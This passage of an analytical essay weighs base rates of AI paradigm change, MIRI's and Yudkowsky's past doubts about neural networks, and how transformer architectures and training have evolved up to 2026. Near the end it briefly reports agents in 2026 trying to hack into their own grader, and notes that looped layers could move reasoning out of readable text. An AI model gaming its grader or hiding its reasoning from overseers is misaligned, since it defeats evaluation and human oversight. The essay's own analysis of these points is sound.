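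Alexander also makes an argument that fits badly with his use of Lindy's law. He says new paradigms have mattered in the past because they let progress continue when more computing power no longer improved the old one's results. LLMs still improve with more computing power, so the companies have no need to risk a new method. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try proposals they already have. On this account, the yearly chance of a change depends little on the transformer's age. It is low now and would become very high as soon as scaling stalled.

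The history of methods gives this account some support. Expert systems were limited by the work of writing and maintaining more rules, and kernel methods needed much more computation as the number of examples grew. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives another example in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict how customers would rate films. The leading entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models of about half a dozen kinds. A programmer today would ask why the team didn't train one much larger model. Yudkowsky explains that before deep learning there was no standard way to get better results by using far more computing power.

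If this is the main cause of change, then predicting the next change means predicting when scaling will stop producing gains, which people can watch for directly. Caves similarly thinks that, in forecasting generally, following a phenomenon as it develops is usually more useful than refining one's prior beliefs about it. But Alexander's account leaves out the kind of change Byrnes expects, in which a small group finds a much cheaper method while LLMs are still improving. Neural networks were also a minority interest before 2012.

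### Later or sooner

People have used the history of changing methods to argue both that human-level AI, or AGI, is further away than it looks and that it is closer. Alexander was answering the argument that it is further away. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued to Byrnes that people expect AGI very soon only because LLMs have succeeded, so someone who thinks LLMs will fall short has no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years. The commenter also pointed out that neuroscience is a pretty old field.

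Yudkowsky argued for an earlier date in response to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 report estimated how much computing power it would take to train a neural network comparable to a human brain, and when people could afford it. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the report gave a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

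Yudkowsky replied with an imaginary conversation between himself and Open Philanthropy. He objected that the forecast estimated the computing power needed for AGI from the methods of 2020, although three decades is long enough for some big paradigm shifts. Researchers look for ways to reach their goals with less computing power, so whatever methods they are using in 2040 should need less than the forecast assumed. He described the last shifts as moving from programs that search a tree of chess moves, to programs that learn from large data sets without an enormous training phase, to huge networks that developers train first and run afterwards. These two changes differ from the ones Cardon and colleagues describe.

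The imaginary Open Philanthropy reasonably replies that if nobody knows whether the methods of 2020 can produce AGI at all, a forecast based on them could as easily be too early as too late. Yudkowsky admits that there is "some justice to that". He then relies on two separate claims, that such estimates are very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, and that he expects it sooner for other reasons.

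One of his own examples shows that a new method can also need more computing power than forecasters expected. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations per second, his estimate for the brain. He was nearly right about the supercomputers. But he was writing when people programmed a chess machine and simply ran it, and he could not have known that the field would move to a method that uses vastly more computing power to train a system than to run it.

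The two sides are easier to compare with a little notation. Let C be the year in which current methods would produce AGI if nobody found anything better, and N the year in which some new method would. AGI then arrives in whichever year comes first:

min(C, N).

Yudkowsky took Cotra's forecast as an estimate of C and pointed out that N might be earlier, which could only bring the date forward. The commenter on Byrnes's essay supposes that C never comes, so everyone must wait for N. These positions are consistent with each other and with any number of past changes. The record of those changes provides a little evidence about N and none about C. The argument from changing methods to method-independent theory requires N to come before C, whatever the date.

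Cotra's forecast now looks too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports that most estimates now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that later dates come mainly from people who expect the current paradigm to fail. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but neural networks remained the leading method while those estimates changed. He had also suspected that the GPT architecture would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, and it has gone well past that.

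## Whether the record justified neglecting neural networks before 2020

Before AlexNet, neural networks had led AI, lost the lead, revived in the 1980s, and faded again. A safety researcher who knew this history might have expected them to fade once more after 2012, and seen little point in learning how to align them. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known alignment researcher to have doubted neural networks in those years, and MIRI did little research on them. But he had rejected this way of reasoning in 2008, so any lesson from his doubts depends on exactly what he said.

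### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a blog post about the supposed choice between logical AI and "connectionist" AI, an older term for neural networks. People who heard that he worked on AI kept asking which kind he built, and he considered the question a triumph of marketing. Neural network enthusiasts argued that logical systems had failed for decades, so neural networks must be the answer. Yudkowsky replied that ten thousand failures don't show what will work, or even which parts of the failed systems to leave out. A computer without a power cord doesn't work, but it doesn't follow that a better computer would have no processor or fan.

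He treated neural networks the same way. He wrote that they too had failed to produce real AI for 30 years, but he didn't think this fact alone supported any particular conclusion, so he was not arguing from their track record. He also believed that old-fashioned symbolic AI would never produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon, but he said he based this on his view of intelligence, not on the record of failed programs.

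He did take one lesson about theory from the history. Seventeen years passed between Rosenblatt's perceptron in 1957 and backpropagation in 1974, although backpropagation needs only calculus. If he hadn't known the history, he would have guessed that the step took between five minutes and three days. He concluded that people who saw no need to start on the theory of safe AI, because AI was 30 years away, badly underestimated how long mathematics takes. One example is weak evidence for that. A reader who remembered the period added that AI researchers then didn't use continuous mathematics and didn't want to see it in their papers, so the delay may reflect the state of the field more than the difficulty of the problem.

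People still disagree about whether Yudkowsky was betting against neural networks. Gwern Branwen, a writer who has followed deep learning closely, says Yudkowsky never denied they could work. According to Branwen, Yudkowsky's main objection was that they were black boxes, which made them much harder to make safe than systems designed from the start to be mathematically tractable. Branwen thinks Yudkowsky was wrong about timing, as was nearly everyone on the forum LessWrong who looked at neural networks in those years.

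A paper on AI as a global risk, which Yudkowsky also published in 2008, supports this reading because it suggests he was not sure that neural networks would fail. He wrote that they had grown more powerful over decades of slow tweaking, that nobody could easily make them less opaque, and that their inventors had not been thinking about long-term safety. In his "nightmare scenario", powerful AI techniques would be mature, but nobody could use them to build safe AI without redoing three decades of work.

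Critics point to Yudkowsky's other writing from the time. In the comments under the 2008 post he called himself "no fan of neurons". Elsewhere he asked why intelligence should emerge from a network just because the network is massively parallel and interconnected like a brain. He thought artificial networks resembled biological ones about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. One critic argued that nobody who expected neural networks to succeed would have written these things. A defender answered that the networks of 2007 were not the ones that later succeeded, because people still had to find the right architectures and buy much faster computers. The defender also thought Yudkowsky would have kept any optimism to himself, to avoid drawing attention to a method he considered dangerous.

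The critic replied with the good point that someone who wanted to avoid drawing attention to neural networks would have done better not to mention them. He could also have published a hash of his prediction, a short code that hides a text but lets people check later that the text has not changed. By the end of the exchange, the defender accepted that the posts were evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement of which research would work, but not necessarily against his judgement of which would be safe.

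The 2008 blog post also partly conflicts with Branwen's reading. Yudkowsky wrote that a neural network was, if anything, *more* analysable than the usual logical program, because it does more of the thinking on the chip, where people can look at it, while the logical program relies on a human to type in the right symbols. He praised one network that controlled a robot that learned to run in about a minute. The network had roughly twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, and its builders knew how it worked. Both readings are probably partly right. Yudkowsky wanted AI that people understood, and he didn't expect large networks that nobody understood to get very far soon.

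### MIRI and neural networks, 2016 to 2023

MIRI did some work on machine learning. In 2016, the year DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Taylor and colleagues published MIRI's agenda for research on learning systems. It covered problems such as how a system could notice that its training data left a question open, and how to limit a system's side effects. But the agenda's main researchers left in 2017, and MIRI did little further work on it.

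In November 2018 Soares described the engineering-heavy work that MIRI had begun. One aim was to find new foundations for optimization, as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent and easier to align from the start. Unlike agent foundations, which was meant to produce theory that held for any method, this work would help only if the method MIRI was trying to invent worked and people building powerful AI then used it.

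Soares's own forecast from that year is known only secondhand. According to a comment in a 2018 discussion with Christiano, he thought that aligned AGI, if anyone managed to build it, would most likely combine ordinary narrow machine learning with components unlike the machine learning of the time. Someone could hold this view about aligned AGI and still expect unaligned AGI to come directly from deep learning.

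Yudkowsky explained the underlying worry in an interview with Sam Harris by analogy with evolution. Natural selection optimized people for a single result, spreading copies of their genes, much as gradient descent optimizes a network for a score. But instead of having that result as a goal, people have hundreds of smaller goals, such as getting food and company. Yudkowsky expected the same of any general intelligence built with methods like the current ones. He thought getting such a system to do even one modest thing safely, such as putting two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the universe, was at least 90 percent of the work.

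Christiano doubted that the analogy showed how hard the problem was. Evolution was not directed at giving people a robust goal, while developers can train an AI on situations in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour. They can also use an AI nearly as capable as the new one to supervise its training, and they do not need the AI to care about one precise thing. Christiano compared the task to breeding animals for docility, which people already know how to do. Neither side's argument depends on how often AI methods change.

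In 2021 the researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI, and Yudkowsky could not think of any. He credited Dario Amodei with something like an advance prediction of the recent progress. But he was still not persuaded that anyone could get human-level performance simply by extending the GPT architecture to 300 trillion parameters (adjustable weights), about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.

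In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not expected stacking more transformer layers to lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had gone past the point where he thought this approach would stop. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. In a TED talk the same year, he guessed that AI smarter than humanity was zero to two transformer-sized breakthroughs away.

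These statements concern different levels of change. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks as a family. His 2023 admission concerned one architecture and what scaling it up could do. His guess in the TED talk left room for two more changes at that level. He does not seem to have published an account of when or why his view of the whole family changed.

In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a commenter claimed from memory that Yudkowsky still favoured symbolic AI around 2015 or 2016. Another participant objected, citing Yudkowsky's 2008 remark about a computer the size of the moon. On 18 January 2026, after finding the old Facebook exchanges, the commenter added a notice that the recollection was wrong in important details and that readers should treat it as unreliable. The case against Yudkowsky therefore cannot use this claim and has to rest on what he published and on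 his own admission.

### People who expected more

Branwen names DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as one person who was right about both the prospects of deep learning and its timing. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. Branwen attributes this forecast partly to projections of growing computing power and partly to Legg's enthusiasm for the neuroscience of the mid-2000s. The projections held up well, but the neuroscience mattered less, since DeepMind has forgotten or abandoned most of the research inspired by it, and transformers are even less brain-inspired than most neural networks.

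Hans Moravec also relied on computing power, and deserves more credit than Yudkowsky gives him. Yudkowsky reads Moravec's 1988 book as forecasting human-level AI by 2010, but a critic who checked the book found that the relevant section is headed "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Moravec expected only the supercomputers to exist by 2010. He thought progress depended on the computing power available to most researchers, who would have to wait longer for machines that powerful.

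Jacob Cannell made the most detailed early case for neural networks on LessWrong in his 2015 post *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He contrasted two views of the mind. The first, which was popular among evolutionary psychologists and influenced much of LessWrong's early writing, holds that the brain is a collection of specialized programs that evolution built in for tasks such as recognizing faces and avoiding predators. The second holds that evolution supplied a general learning algorithm, a reward system and a rough layout, and that the brain learns nearly everything else. Copying the brain would mean working out a great many separate programs if the first view is right, whereas one good learning algorithm and enough computing power might reproduce most of what the brain does if the second is.

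Cannell's evidence for the second view included an experiment from 2000 in which researchers rerouted ferrets' visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex and let the ferrets see, though not quite as well as usual. Similarly, some blind people who navigate by the echoes of clicks process those sounds largely in regions that would otherwise handle vision. Cannell also pointed out how little the genome can specify, as Byrnes did a decade later.

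He then explained why neural networks had looked unpromising for so long. They worked on small problems in the 1980s but did not scale well, and no theory suggested that they ever would. Researchers also feared that training, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, might get stuck at a local minimum, where no small change helps even though much better weights exist elsewhere. By 2015 they had learned that this was rarely the main problem in very large networks, which have so many weights that some small change nearly always reduces the errors further.

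By then, deep learning led the main benchmarks in vision and speech recognition and was doing well on various language tasks and Atari games. Cannell concluded that simple networks with general learning algorithms were a path to AGI, and "perhaps the only viable path". Yudkowsky's voodoo doll analogy fairly answers the weaker version of this argument, which relies on a general resemblance to the brain. It is less effective against Cannell's version, because he could also report that some trained networks had developed internal representations similar to those in the matching regions of the cortex.

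Most people who took neural networks seriously were still far less confident than Cannell or Legg. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen (2026) recalls that while writing a textbook of that name between 2011 and 2015, he expected AGI based on neural networks to be many decades away. He took the book down in November 2026 because he no longer wanted to help train people to build such systems.

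In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. About 40 percent chose artificial neural networks, nearly half chose cognitive science, about a fifth chose logic-based systems, and about a third chose methods that nobody yet knew. Many of the respondents had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on general AI, so they were not typical machine learning researchers. But even this group chose neural networks about twice as often as logic-based systems. Very few people in 2013 would have been surprised to hear that neural networks mattered, though it was a surprise that they went so far so soon.

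### What a base rate would have supported in 2015

Some people argue from the history of changing methods, though Yudkowsky did not, and their argument can be tested on this case. A researcher in 2015 could have taken the rates from Hao's history and assumed that each would stay constant. The estimated chance that neural networks would keep the lead until AGI would then have depended heavily on when the researcher expected AGI.

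| Changes counted, 1957–2018 | No change by 2030 | No change by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Five (Hao's list) | 29% | 6% |
| Three (close relatives merged) | 48% | 18% |
| One (hand-coding to learning) | 78% | 56% |

Suppose a tenth of the value of work on neural networks carried over to the next method. Counting five changes of method and assuming AGI in 2050, the work would have kept about 15 percent of its expected value, so it looked unlikely to stay useful. With AGI in 2030 it would have kept 36 percent, or 80 percent if one counted only one change. The expert survey that Ord cited in 2014 put the median date for AGI at 2040 or 2050, so a researcher who accepted Hao's list and the usual dates had a reasonable argument for working on something else.

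The expected date of AGI depended partly on the expected method. People expected AGI to take until 2050 partly because they did not think neural networks would be enough. Legg thought they might be, and expected AGI by the mid-2020s. So a researcher who used the survey's late date to argue that neural networks would be obsolete by then was partly assuming the conclusion. It would have been better to separate the case where neural networks were enough and AGI came early from the case where they were not and it came late. Research on neural networks was valuable mainly in the first case, and counting past changes in method does not show how likely that case was.

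A high rate of change also lowers confidence in every method, including the leader's rivals. Suppose that eleven families of method compete, and that whenever the leader falls, each of the others is equally likely to replace it. If r is the yearly rate of change and k the number of families, the chance that today's leader is in the lead t years from now, either because it never lost the lead or because it came back, is

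1/k + (1 − 1/k) × e^(−rtk/(k−1)).

With Hao's five changes, neural networks in 2015 had a 33 percent chance of being the leading method in 2030, and each rival had about a 7 percent chance. For 2050 the figures are 13 percent and 9 percent. In this model, the leader's advantage shrinks over time but never becomes a disadvantage. Someone with an hour to spend on the safety of a single method should still have spent it on neural networks.

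A real forecaster might have had reasons to think one rival especially promising, which would change these numbers. Some of the rivals did not exist in 2015, so nobody could have worked on them directly. That is a fair argument for method-independent theory, provided researchers could make enough progress on it, but it doesn't support working on logic, kernel methods or a hoped-for replacement for gradient descent.

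Neural networks had also come back before. A comeback is better evidence for a method than a first success, because the method has already withstood a serious attempt to explain why it fails. Backpropagation had overcome Minsky and Papert's objection, and by 2012 researchers had the data and computing power that the networks of the 1980s lacked. Even with these, an expert system would still have needed somebody to write all the rules.

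### 2012, 2016 and 2019

At the end of 2012, the new evidence was mostly AlexNet's victory in a single contest. The network had trained on more than a million labelled pictures using two gaming graphics cards. The win showed that neural networks scaled better than their critics had thought. It did not show much about reasoning or language, and support vector machines had won contests too. A safety researcher who saw the result and kept working on decision theory was not making an obvious mistake.

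By 2016 neglecting neural networks was harder to defend. They had taken over one field after another, using much the same learning algorithm each time. DeepMind's Atari program learned dozens of games from the screen and the score. The comparison with expert systems fails here, because the builders of DENDRAL could not have reused its rules about mass spectrometers to configure computer orders. Progress in Go was also surprisingly fast. In 2014 Bostrom wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate, but AlphaGo's victory came less than two years later.

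AlphaGo combined its networks with a search through possible moves, which Shannon had described in 1950. Someone who expected AGI to mix machine learning with other components, as Soares reportedly did, could have counted AlphaGo as support for that view. But the search had been available for decades, and the change was in the networks.

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, removed much of the remaining doubt about generality. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the web, but it could also summarize articles, answer questions about a passage and translate a little, though it did several of these tasks badly. The AI researcher François Chollet wrote in the same year that AI systems were brittle, needed huge amounts of data and could not handle situations slightly different from their training. This was accurate for the systems of the time, and the disagreement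 was about whether larger ones would have the same faults.

How far these results should have moved someone depends on how distinctive they were. Suppose a researcher in 2012 gave neural networks a 10 percent chance of being enough for human-level AI, the figure Christiano used in 2016 as a lower bound. Suppose also that AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-2 were each three times as likely to happen if neural networks were enough as they were if not. The odds then go from 1 to 9 against to

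(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3,

which is a probability of 75 percent. If each result was only 1.2 times as likely, the probability rises to just 16 percent. A sceptic could defend the lower factor by pointing to Deep Blue, which mastered chess without bringing anyone much closer to general intelligence. I.e., impressive results on a single task are common in AI. But that defence got weaker with every new field in which the same algorithm worked, and by 2019 it was no longer a strong one.

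The three results were not independent, so multiplying the factors exaggerates their combined weight. Even so, someone who started at 10 percent and was still at 10 percent at the end of 2019 needed an argument for giving the results no weight.

### The forecast, the research and the reasons

Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong, as he has said. Neural networks went much further than he expected in 2008, and transformers went further than he expected even after GPT-3. Many others shared his view in 2008. Branwen remembers the neural networks of that time as astonishingly unimpressive, and says that even their most enthusiastic promoters boasted mainly of winning a contest on handwritten digits. The later error is harder to excuse, because the evidence was much better by then and a few people, including Amodei, had read it correctly.

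It was sensible for a few alignment researchers to study something other than the leading method. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, calls the agent foundations work "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas became basic to how people discuss agency in AI. Sabien also says that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing, but still considers it the right bet. These are an employee's judgments in hindsight, however, and Sabien gives no figure for how likely MIRI thought the push was to succeed.

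The attempt to replace gradient descent was the weakest of these choices. It could succeed only if a small nonprofit found an alternative to the method that most of the field was improving, and AI companies then adopted it before neural networks became dangerous. Useful safety work on neural networks was possible at the time. Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published their method of learning from human feedback in 2017, while MIRI was starting its new programme.

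Opacity has held up best among Yudkowsky's reasons. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, said in 2023 that researchers still did not know what the networks do. But opacity is a reason to wish that people would build AI some other way and gives no grounds to expect that they will, so the choice to work on something else still depended on a forecast of which methods people would use. One critic said that it doesn't help much to say other methods would have been safer if none of them ever had a chance.

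Sabien would dispute how much the forecast mattered, and writes that symbolic AI versus deep learning "was never a crux" for Yudkowsky or MIRI. In Sabien's account, Yudkowsky has always been fairly agnostic about how people will build superintelligence. He thinks any system powerful enough to end wars or greatly extend human life will be very hard to make safe, even if its builders understand every part. Deep learning makes this harder because builders don't have that understanding. Sabien compares this to playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, where everybody knows the program will win even though nobody can predict its moves.

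The writer Clara Collier sees the same consistency as a fault. In her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, she observed that the core of MIRI's story has not changed, although modern AI has a completely different architecture and training from anything Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. She thought some of the differences might count against MIRI's story. For example, the most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. Sabien replies that the book and its online supplement discuss this point at length.

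Sabien may well be right that the *danger* did not depend on the forecast, since an argument that any superintelligence would be hard to align also applies to neural networks. But Sabien allows one exception, that a particular architecture might be what makes reliable alignment possible, and MIRI's 2018 programme relied on it. Whether neural networks would win was therefore a crux for deciding what to study, and the evidence on that question had been moving steadily against MIRI since 2012.

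The opacity of neural networks could equally well have led MIRI to study them. If the leading method is powerful and poorly understood, somebody should try to understand it as early as possible. Chris Olah and others at AI companies were already studying what individual neurons in image-recognition networks responded to.

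## What a decade of transformers does to the estimate

Researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. Nine and a half years later, in December 2026, neural networks are still the leading family of methods. Domingos expected the 2020s to bring a new dominant technique, and his forecast has three years left. Within the neural network family, developers have changed the training recipe several times and have altered the architecture so much that people can reasonably disagree about whether some of the newest models are still transformers.

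### What remains of the 2017 design

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention lets each token (a word or part of a word) draw on information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka compared GPT-2, from 2019, with open models from 2024 and 2025 and found them surprisingly similar in structure. Developers had changed how the model keeps track of word order, let groups of attention units share stored data, and replaced the mathematical function inside the feed-forward network. Raschka asked whether the field was doing more than polishing the same foundations.

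The feed-forward networks in large models have since changed a great deal. Most of the large models in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), now use a mixture of experts. In this design, each layer contains many small networks, and a learned router sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts in a layer and routes each token to 16. The catalogue lists K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 3.7 percent are active for any one token.

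Attention has changed more recently. In the 2017 design, the model scores every token against every other, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much work. The model also has to store data about every token it has read. Linear attention avoids both costs. The model reads the tokens in order and updates a running memory of fixed size. Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, gives formulas for the difference. If n is the number of tokens and d is the width of an attention head (one of the units that do the comparing), ordinary attention stores 2 × n × d numbers per head and a simple version of linear attention stores d × d. The first is larger by a factor of

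2n / d.

With a typical width of 128 and a text of a million tokens, ordinary attention stores about 16,000 times as much.

A model with linear attention has to fit everything it keeps from earlier text into a small memory, so it can't always recover an exact word from far back. Recurrent networks had the same weakness, and linear attention is partly a return to them. Researchers had proposed versions of it by 2020, but these lost too much accuracy, and Raschka never saw one in a leading open-weight model. In 2025 developers began to combine linear and full attention, often with three linear layers for each full one.

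The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in a model in June 2025 and dropped it from the next one because it did badly at reasoning and long conversations. Moonshot tried a hybrid with 48 billion parameters that October, then built K3 on much the same design at almost 60 times the size. Alibaba's Qwen team first offered a hybrid as a side project. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the team had moved the design into its main line of models by February 2026.

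According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of K3's 93 layers use linear attention, and the other 24 attend to every earlier token. In its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, each of those 24 layers attends only to a selection of at most 2,048 earlier tokens. So no layer of K3.1 Pro uses attention in its 2017 form. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell how far their models have moved from the 2017 design.

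Whether K3.1 Pro is a transformer depends on how one classifies hybrids. Raschka considers the Qwen and Kimi hybrids transformers with parts borrowed from state-space models, which are modern relatives of recurrent networks. He considers some other hybrids, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 48 state-space layers and only 12 attention layers, to be state-space models with parts borrowed from transformers, but admits that one could put them all in a single category. Companies also keep releasing much plainer models, such as IBM's Granite 4.1 in April 2026. If the transformer does lose its lead, it may lose it one layer at a time, and nobody will be able to say in which year it happened. This would make it hard to base a forecast on counting changes of architecture.

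Most of these changes are about efficiency. In *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, Raschka observes that reasoning models and agents keep many more tokens in context, and that developers have steadily added tricks to reduce the computing resources this requires.

### Diffusion and loops

Text diffusion looks like a bigger break. An ordinary LLM writes one token at a time, while a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in many of them on each pass, building on the previous passes. Raschka estimates that a 2,000-token answer might take 20 to 60 passes instead of 2,000 steps. But tokens chosen at once may not fit together. If someone asks for one of New York, New Orleans, Mexico City and Panama City, the model may pick "New" as the most likely first word and "City" as the most likely second, producing "New City", which is not on the list.

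The startup Inception has taken this approach furthest. Its *Diffusion at Scale*, from October 2026, introduces Mercury 3, which is more than 40 times the size of the company's first model. Mercury 3 beats OpenAI's and Anthropic's small, fast models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on a range of benchmarks and writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, four to eight times as fast as they do. Inception does not claim to match those companies' best models.

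Diffusion models are also closer to ordinary LLMs than they seem. Most use a transformer but let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. They differ mainly in training, where the model learns to fill in blanks throughout a text instead of predicting what comes next. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes how Google converted a finished Gemma 4 model to diffusion with less than 10 percent of the tokens used to train the original. The converted model can still write one token at a time, with only slightly worse results. By the definitions used here, diffusion is closer to a new training recipe than to a new architecture.

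Other developers send each token through some of the same layers more than once. GLM-5.4, from China's Z.ai, has 78 layers and runs 28 of them twice, so each token goes through 106. This gives the model more computation per token without more weights. It could also move reasoning out of the written text and into the network, where people can't read it. The gains so far are modest. Raschka reports in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that Nanbeige's developers found barely any benefit from more than two passes in Nanbeige 4.2, a small model that runs all its layers twice.

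### Changes of recipe

The training recipe has changed most often. The first transformers learned from sentences paired with human translations. From 2018, OpenAI pretrained its GPT models on ordinary text. Learning from human feedback became standard with ChatGPT in 2022. In 2024, developers added large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which a model works through problems step by step and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

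That is three changes in nine and a half years, or about 0.32 a year. If the rate stayed constant, today's recipe would have a 21 percent chance of lasting another five years. The latest change is still under way. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model shares its base with K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning afterwards, across hundreds of kinds of task.

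### Gauthier's nine features, eight years later

Gauthier expected most of the nine features to be obsolete within decades. The features span the three levels of change, since some concern how people use a system and others concern how it learns. Here is how they stand in December 2026.

| Feature in 2018 | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers train a system first and deploy it afterwards | Mostly holds. Released models have fixed weights, though they can use new information within a conversation. |
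| Reinforcement learning | Holds, and matters more than it did for language models in 2018. |
| Data whose statistics stay the same | Weakened. Pretraining uses a fixed collection, but in reinforcement learning the data change as the model does. |
| A fixed set of separate actions | Holds formally. K3.1 Pro picks each token from a list of about 164,000. |
| Actions whose effects the designer specified | Gone for agents. One that can write and run programs can do things no designer listed. |
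| Learning by a series of small adjustments | Holds. |
| A fixed number of parameters | Holds, though many systems also look things up in outside documents. |
| Separate tasks | Weakened. One model does thousands of jobs, but developers still score it on separate tasks in training. |
| Probability as the framework for learning | Mostly holds. LLMs still learn to assign probabilities to tokens. |

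One feature has gone and two are noticeably weaker. That might look like a poor result for Gauthier, but "decades" means at least twenty years. If half the features were to go in twenty years, at a steady rate, the number gone after eight would be about

9 × (1 − 2^(−8/20)) = 2.2.

So the record fits the forecast reasonably well, although another reader could easily score two or three rows differently.

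The list was less useful for predicting which safety problems would last. By Gauthier's count, the problem of specifying rewards depended on at least four of these features, including the one that no longer holds. Researchers had stated the problem in terms of that feature, but it persists without it, as when agents tried to hack into their own grader in 2026. Giving an agent actions whose effects nobody specified made the problem worse.

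### What eight quiet years are worth

In January 2019, someone who treated Hao's five changes in 61 years as a constant rate should have given neural networks about a 52 percent chance of keeping the lead until now. They did keep it, but an outcome with roughly even odds can't change the estimate much. The rate falls from five changes in 61 years to five in 69.

| Changes counted, 1957–2018 | Yearly rate in 2019 | Chance of no change, 2019–2026 | Yearly rate now | Chance of no change in the next 10 years |
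|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five (Hao's list) | 8.2% | 52% | 7.2% | 48% |
| Three (close relatives merged) | 4.9% | 67% | 4.3% | 65% |
| One (hand-coding to learning) | 1.6% | 88% | 1.4% | 87% |

The last column is only two to four percentage points higher than the same calculation gave for the ten years after 2018. The result of the more cautious formula, which allows for not knowing the true rate, rises by about the same amount, from 40 to 44 percent on Hao's list. The quiet years also don't settle which count is the better guide. They were about 1.7 times as likely at the lowest rate as at the highest, so a forecaster who thought those two rates equally plausible in 2019 should now favour the lower one by 63 to 37.

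The expected date of human-level AI makes a much bigger difference. Based on Hao's list, neural networks had an 8 percent chance in 2019 of leading without a break until 2050. They have now led for eight of those 31 years, and their chance of leading for the rest is 19 percent. But many forecasters now expect human-level AI at least a decade earlier than they did in 2019. If it arrives at the end of 2032, neural networks have a 65 percent chance of still being in the lead. Even at the replacement rate estimated in 2019, the chance would be 61 percent.

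Someone could therefore have kept believing that AI methods change often, yet gone from thinking that neural networks would almost certainly be obsolete before the important systems arrived to thinking that they probably won't be. As in 2015, this reasoning is partly circular, because the expected date depends on the expected method. Still, anyone who uses the historical rate of change to argue for method-independent theory now has to explain why the important systems are far enough away for that rate to matter.

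### Where the efficiency came from

We can learn little from the number of changes, so their causes matter more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined one cause by investigating which inventions had reduced the computing power needed to train language models. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. That reduction could have come from many small improvements or a few large ones.

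They first took a small transformer and replaced modern components, such as the activation function, the method of encoding word order and the optimizer, which adjusts the weights, with older versions. For each change, they measured how much more computing power the network needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from moving to transformers, predicted a total gain of almost 22-fold, but the researchers found only a 7.9-fold gain when they measured everything together.

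Then they tested whether the gains depend on scale. Suppose that, as computing power C grows, the avoidable part of an old method's error falls as a × C^(−α), and that of a new method as b × C^(−β). The new method can match the old one with less computing power by a factor of

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If the two exponents are equal, the new method saves the same proportion of computing power at every scale. If β is larger, the saving grows without limit as scale increases. Transformers from 2017 and modern ones had almost the same exponent. But Gundlach and colleagues found that modern transformers had a larger exponent than LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks of the time. The transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at a high level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower level, which took more computing power to reach.

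Extending these curves to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360, of which the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Because gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, and

log 352 / log 3,360 = 72 percent.

Another 16 percent came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. All the other improvements counted made up the remaining 12 percent.

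These figures are extrapolated a very long way from experiments whose largest network had 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers, but not LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues left out most of what has happened since 2023, including reinforcement learning. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, though such models cost more to run. So the study probably understates the importance of changes in method.

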